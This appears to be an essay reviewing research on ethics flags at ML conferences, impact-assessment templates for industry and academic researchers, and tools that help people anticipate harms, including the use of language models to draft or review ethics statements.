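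Many flags probably didn't require a change to the research. An author who adds the discussion that a reviewer asked for has complied, but the change counts as "mainly rhetorical". Other flags are mistaken. If a quarter of the 446 papers had no real ethical issue, as at NeurIPS in 2022, and none of those papers changed, the share of the rest that changed would be 23%.

Flags can also concern misconduct, which authors can't fix by redesigning a study. The ICML form reproduced in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) lists plagiarism alongside privacy and human rights. For its 2026 conference, ICLR treated references invented by AI writing tools as violations of its Code of Ethics. This may be one reason the number of flagged papers rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026, but Nishi and colleagues don't investigate the increase.

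On the other hand, 17% is too high as an estimate of the changes that flags caused, because some of the 76 teams would have made their changes anyway. Nishi and colleagues had no comparison group of unflagged papers, so they can't tell how many authors add a safety evaluation between submissions without being flagged. Authors may also have reported for the first time something they had done all along.

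Reviewers raise flags so inconsistently that a comparison group should be possible. Researchers could collect papers on generating realistic faces, for example, some flagged and some not, and count how many in each group had new protections in the next version. The difference would show much more about the effect of a flag than flagged papers alone.

### Should a flag follow the paper?

Nishi and colleagues' main proposal is to require authors who resubmit a paper to disclose earlier ethics flags. Authors would tell the new conference confidentially what kind of concern was raised and whether they had changed the research or disputed the objection. An independent ethics reviewer would then assess the concern. The ordinary reviewers and area chairs would not see the earlier review or learn where it came from.

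The confidentiality is important because knowing about an earlier rejection can bias reviewers. In a randomised trial, *Prior and Prejudice* (2020) found that novice reviewers judged a paper more harshly if they knew that another conference had rejected it. According to *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (2025), more than half of the researchers who avoid conferences with fully open reviews mention this bias. Some reported that they or a close collaborator had substantially revised a paper and still received word-for-word copies of its old reviews. ICLR already makes flags public, so reviewers elsewhere can look them up, although NeurIPS tells its reviewers not to seek out earlier reviews.

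If later conferences could see earlier ethics concerns, authors would have a reason to keep the promises they make in a rebuttal. This need not take much paperwork. ACL Rolling Review already asks authors who resubmit to it for a link to the previous submission and a copy of it. The bigger difficulty is that flags can be wrong, and authors might have to defend themselves at one conference after another because a single reviewer ticked a box by mistake. It would be fairer to pass on only the concerns that an ethics reviewer had upheld. Conferences would then have to review the ethics of papers they were about to reject, as NeurIPS did in 2021, which takes many more specialists.

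Nishi and colleagues also want reviewers to be better matched to papers, because authors dismiss criticism from people who seem to misunderstand their work. NeurIPS already assigned ethics reviewers by expertise in 2021, but the reviewers still often disagreed.

They also propose requiring an ethics submission before the full paper, while authors can still change their data collection and experiments. This might have helped the paper that NeurIPS rejected in 2021 for lack of time. But researchers often don't know a year ahead where they will submit, and after a rejection they may try another conference within weeks. Unless conferences recognised one another's early ethics reviews, a rejected team could be unable to submit to the next one.

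Reviewing every project early would also take far more ethics reviewers than have volunteered. NeurIPS received 13,321 submissions in 2023, and 396 people answered its call for ethics reviewers that year. If each reviewer had taken five papers, the most NeurIPS asked of them in 2026, a single early review of every submission would have needed almost 2,700 people. A conference could start with teams that plan to build a new dataset. In 2023 reviewers flagged papers in the datasets track more than three times as often as those in the main track, and consent and privacy are much easier to deal with before anyone has collected the data.

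## Impact assessment templates for industry researchers

Researchers at technology companies submit papers to the same conferences as academics, so they fill in the same checklists. Before they submit, their employer decides whether they have to write about harm, who reads what they write and whether it has any consequences. Their assessments often stay private because they describe unpublished work. A product team may start using a result before the paper comes out.

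Microsoft requires its product teams to complete an impact assessment before launching any AI-based feature. Such forms suit a product with a known use better than research that others could use in many ways. In *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers* (2024), Deng, Barocas and Vaughan therefore designed a template for company researchers and asked the researchers what had stopped them from assessing harm before. Barocas and Vaughan worked at Microsoft Research, where Deng was an intern.

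### What stops company researchers

In the summer of 2023, Deng and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers from 12 companies, most of them very large. Many thought that research affects society only when it becomes part of a product. Researchers close to a launch therefore had a reason to think about harm. One who worked on graphics algorithms saw no need to, because customers would never use them directly.

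But even researchers whose work did reach products often didn't know when or how. One who worked on accessible mobile apps blamed non-disclosure agreements between teams in the same company. Another said that after a product team takes the results, "you basically lose control". Many concluded that harm was the product team's responsibility, but product teams don't always know the weaknesses of the research. One researcher said that by the time they published a paper on the limitations of some AI models, the product team had already built the models into new features to meet a quarterly goal.

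Speaking up could also be awkward or risky. A junior researcher working on face-swapping software worried about misuse, especially by users under 18, but kept quiet to avoid being "a buzz killer" when the manager was so excited. Company researchers who are frank about harm may also lose their jobs, a bigger loss than the paper or grant an academic might lose. Another researcher said that layoffs of AI ethics researchers had made colleagues reluctant to tell their managers about possible harms.

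Twenty-three of the 25 researchers, some of whom worked on responsible AI, confused harm to society with research integrity or the protection of study participants, much as many Stanford applicants did. The researchers' companies often gave them little help. One researcher's team held brainstorming sessions on the benefits of its projects and wrote up the results, but discussed possible harms only in spontaneous conversations.

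### Academics put it off too

For *That's important, but...* (2023), Do, Pang and colleagues interviewed 20 computer scientists at 10 North American universities. All 20 said researchers should consider the unintended consequences of their work, but none did so proactively. They thought about consequences mainly when a grant application, an IRB form or a conference required it.

Some researchers trusted the IRB to catch harms that it isn't allowed to consider. Others reasoned that they meant well, or that their work was too obscure for anyone to bother misusing. Students relied on their advisers to spot problems, while several professors assumed that ethics courses had prepared the students. Many also had no method for anticipating harm and felt pressure to publish quickly. One new professor accepted some responsibility but felt "incredibly ill-equipped to do anything useful about it".

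The same people did change course when they could see a problem. Thirteen told Do and colleagues that unintended consequences had affected their later decisions. Three adjusted a current project, three found a new research direction, three dropped a project or idea, and the others called in experts. One changed topic partly because of Reddit comments on a video of the project. Although these are self-reports, they are fairly specific, and they suggest that researchers act more readily on a harm they can see than on one they have to imagine.

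Imagining how research might be misused can also sometimes change what researchers study. One student recalled that an adviser had turned down an idea at the start of the student's PhD because of its possible negative uses, a decision that would not appear in an ethics statement. Another student complained that conference statements make researchers think about society "when they are writing", not "when they are designing studies".

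### Ten design considerations

Each of the 25 company researchers brought one of their own papers to the interview and tried out a draft template on it. Sixteen experts, who had built or reviewed impact assessments or worked on responsible computing more generally, also criticised the drafts. Deng and colleagues went through seven versions and drew ten design considerations from the advice:

| Design consideration | What the final template does about it |
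|---|---|
| Help researchers think about different kinds of impact | Lists types of people affected and types of impact, with examples |
| Let them work in any order | Leaves the three parts on impact unnumbered |
| Let them return to it during the project | Tells them to revise their answers as the research develops |
| Cover risks specific to their field | Not much |
| Show what they gain from it | Explains the benefits in an introductory video |
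| Suggest ways to deal with harm and help set priorities | Ends with a section on mitigation |
| Admit the limits of any assessment | Describes itself as a starting point |
| Make clear who will read it and what depends on it | Leaves this to the company |
| Let teams learn from each other's assessments | Leaves this to the company |
| Fit in with the company's other procedures | Leaves this to the company |

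At Stanford, a panel can delay funding, but each company has to decide for itself who reads the completed template and what depends on it. The choice of readers seems to matter. One expert reported a "drastic improvement" in the quality of assessments at their organisation after researchers heard that managers and some top executives would read them. Some experts wanted to share good completed assessments as examples for beginners, but two feared that researchers would copy them.

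*The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (Smith, Deng and colleagues, 2025) goes further on risks specific to AI. It gives AI developers separate questions for six stages of a project, from choosing the problem to monitoring a model in use. At the start, developers consider whether the task needs AI at all. That question could change a project more than any other, but only if the team reads it early. Using the playbook is voluntary.

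### Sixteen questions

The Societal Impact Assessment template contains 16 questions in four sections. Suppose a company's research lab is building the student-retention system. The team first describes the project in language a product or legal team could follow, and lists what it will release (such as a paper, data, code or a demo) and to whom. It then describes the intended uses, including any in the company's own products.

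In the section on impact, the team identifies the people and institutions affected, describes the best outcome for each, and then turns to negative effects. It starts with the limitations of the research and considers three ways in which harm could arise:

- **Accidental misuse:** a school might use the system on much younger students than those in the training data.
- **Deliberate abuse:** a lender might buy the predictions and turn down students who seem likely to drop out.
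- **Intended use:** the system might do its job by concentrating on students who are easy to retain.

Researchers who consider only malicious users would miss harm from intended use. Two of the 25 researchers at first mentioned only malicious uses, then found accidental ones while working through the draft.

In the final section, on mitigation, the team judges each harm by how likely and how large it is, whether it falls on particular groups, and when it would happen. It marks each harm as high or low priority, and says how it could mitigate the serious ones and make sure the mitigation happens. If the team can't do something itself, it describes how it will encourage others to.

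Stanford's template is stricter than the company version because it has researchers write a commitment about the research beside every risk. The company version better reflects how little control some researchers have, but it also lets them pass a problem to the product team, as many were already doing. One expert thought this was acceptable as long as researchers state clearly who is now responsible.

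### Did the interns change their projects?

Deng and colleagues tested the template on 15 research interns, mostly PhD students, at one large US technology company. Full-time researchers were reluctant to commit the time, and some worried that rivals would hear about their unpublished projects. Each intern had a week to complete the template for a current project. Four of the projects were at an early stage, eight were under way and three were nearly ready for publication.

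The interns spent about 80 minutes on the template and wrote about 800 words on average. That is several times as long as a typical NeurIPS statement, although part of the template only describes the project.

The test measured what the interns thought of the template. On a five-point scale, they rated it 4.07 for helping them identify negative impacts and 3.67 for helping them prepare mitigations. Fourteen of the 15 thought it would help them draft an impact statement for a paper. All of them would recommend it to other researchers, but only seven agreed that they would use it again themselves. Many found it too long. One intern would fill it in if the team were going to discuss it at a meeting, but might not otherwise.

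One intern described a specific design change but had not yet made it. This intern was developing technology for blind people and had assumed it could do no harm. While filling in the template, the intern found "unintended consequences I never thought of" and said they would update the system's design to reduce them. At least eight interns said the exercise had made their research more rigorous or suggested new directions, but the paper does not describe any resulting changes.

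A week is probably too short to see many changes, and the study had no comparison group. Deng and colleagues chose not to analyse what the interns wrote, because doing so would have revealed unpublished projects, so outsiders can't judge whether the harms the interns named were serious or their mitigations any good. A longer study of full-time researchers, which they recommend, would have the same problem unless the company let someone read the answers.

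### When staff ignore the template

People who volunteer to test a template are at least willing to fill one in. Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied a less willing group in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (RAI stands for responsible AI). In 2023, they spent about 22 hours observing and interviewing staff at a technology organisation that was trying to introduce responsible-AI practices.

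The governance team had prepared templates, step-by-step instructions and training, but the data scientists largely ignored them. One skipped the sections on fairness and validation and filled in only what she needed for her immediate task. A developer said she would use the templates only if she had to. Another team completed them after the work was done, solely to show clients that it had complied, so the templates can't have influenced the design.

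This evidence comes from a single organisation, where the data scientists were building systems for clients, not publishing research. Still, it suggests that better questions won't help much if people think the questions are irrelevant to them. Making the form compulsory would produce more completed forms, but these can mean little, as with the team that filled in its templates for clients.

### Tools that suggest possible harms

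If researchers react mainly to harms they can see, a tool might work better if it shows them examples. *BLIP* (Pang, Santy and colleagues, 2024) presents a searchable catalogue of things that have gone wrong with technology, extracted from magazine articles by a language model. Two of the paper's authors had also worked on the interviews with academics.

Nine computer scientists listed harms in their own field, first from memory, then with a web search, then with BLIP. They named an average of 6.1 from memory, and added 3.9 by searching and another 7.0 with BLIP. The last gain is impressive because they had already run out of ideas in both earlier rounds. However, everyone used BLIP last and could copy items straight from the screen, so the count doesn't show how much thinking they did.

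In a second study, six PhD students used BLIP for their own projects. They found an average of 7.7 relevant articles in about 13 minutes, but only three said they would use it for future projects. One who worked on robots felt unqualified to deal with the economic harms in the catalogue. Another had learned a lot but wasn't sure that thinking about such things was a technical researcher's job. Pang and colleagues accept that a tool alone can't settle this.

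Farsight is a tool that shows people building AI applications AI-generated examples of uses, affected groups and harms, along with reports of past incidents. *Farsight* (2024) tests whether people are better at finding harms without the tool after they have used it. First, 42 people recruited at Google named possible harms of an email summariser without help. They were then randomly assigned to practise on another application with Farsight, a simpler version of it or a written guide. Finally, they named harms of an article summariser, again without help.

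People who had used Farsight named 2.4 more harms than before, and those who had used the simpler version named 3.0 more. The group with the written guide did not improve. Expert raters found no significant change in how likely or severe the harms were, but they hardly agreed (kappa of 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity), so they could easily have missed a real change. The article summariser was also very similar to the email summariser, and the whole test took only 60 to 90 minutes. The test shows that people can learn to list more harms, at least for a short time, but it didn't measure whether anyone built a different application.

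Nahar and colleagues also followed up on what participants did. They recruited 29 practitioners by advertising a study of machine-learning evaluation without emphasising ethics, to attract people who don't usually volunteer for ethics research. Participants first looked for harms in their own project without help. They then did a similar task with two AI-written stories about possible harms, either both plain or both vivid. The paper calls the vivid stories "sticky". In one of them, a maintenance system neglects a lift because only one disabled employee uses it, and he gets trapped inside during a shareholder meeting.

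| Average per person | Plain stories | Vivid stories |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent without stories | 7.5 | 5.4 |
| Minutes spent with stories | 8.3 | 16.6 |
| Harms named without stories | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Harms named with stories | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| Categories of harm without stories | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| New categories with stories | 0.3 | 1.4 |

People who read vivid stories spent twice as long on the second task as those who read plain ones and found about 4.5 times as many new categories of harm. The 4.5 figure overstates the effect, because the vivid-story group had started with fewer categories and so had more left to find. Over the two tasks combined, that group averaged about 2.2 categories and the other 1.5, which is still a worthwhile difference for two short stories.

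Two months later, the team asked 25 of the participants whether they had done anything as a result, and nine replied. All six from the vivid-story group described changes, such as recruiting more diverse people for data collection, having experts review data or checking labels more strictly. None of the three from the plain-story group had changed anything specific.

A handful of people reported these changes themselves, and those who had done something were probably more likely to reply. Even so, the changes are more concrete than the intern's plan, and they come from a study with a comparison group. The team could check most of the changes if it had access to the participants' project documents from before and after.

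### When a language model writes the statement

All three tools use language models, so researchers could easily have a model write the whole statement, and the text would probably read well. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Supporting Anticipatory Impact Assessment* (2024) rated AI-written descriptions of harm for coherence, detail, relevance and plausibility, and found that a small open model trained on news reports did about as well as a larger one. Models have improved greatly since then. For *RiskRAG* (2025), 50 AI developers compared automatically generated risk reports with the risk sections in the existing documentation of the same AI models. The generated reports scored better on every measure, even though the researchers had picked models with relatively full risk sections. But the developers only read the reports, so the result doesn't show what people learn by writing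 one.

A researcher who pastes in a competent draft from a language model hasn't spent any time imagining harm, which is a problem for the argument that writing makes researchers think. The statement could still be useful in other ways. Researchers can be held to a promise whoever drafted it, and a panel can object to a model's text as easily as to a person's. The panel might even start with a more complete list of risks. But it could no longer treat a detailed statement as evidence that its author had thought about the project.

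*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) warns more generally that people who keep using AI for tasks they could do themselves may let it replace their own judgement and learning. Tests of harm-suggestion tools had mixed results. After using Farsight, people found more harms on their own, so suggestions don't necessarily stop people thinking. But one participant in the plain-story group chose the most relevant story and asked, "So can I just copy and paste it". Another wrote only that the harm was the one mentioned in the generated scenarios.

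Reviewers may also be tempted to rely on a language model. *EthicAlly* (Grohmann, 2025) presents a prototype that sends a social-science proposal to a language model and returns a report within about a minute. The report lists ethical issues, mostly about research participants, gives a risk score from 1 to 5, and suggests improvements. Grohmann, who chairs a research ethics committee in Austria, wants researchers to use it before they apply to a committee and doesn't want AI to make the decision. One concern Grohmann discusses is that committee members might think less carefully if they believe an AI system has already done the work. If the researcher also relies on a model, a project could be approved without anyone having thought about its harms.

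A sensible precaution is to have researchers write their own list before they see the model's, as participants did in the BLIP and sticky-story studies. The researchers could then say which of the model's suggestions apply to their project and what they will change. A conference would struggle to check which list came first, but a company that runs its own form could hide the suggestions until the researcher submits a list.
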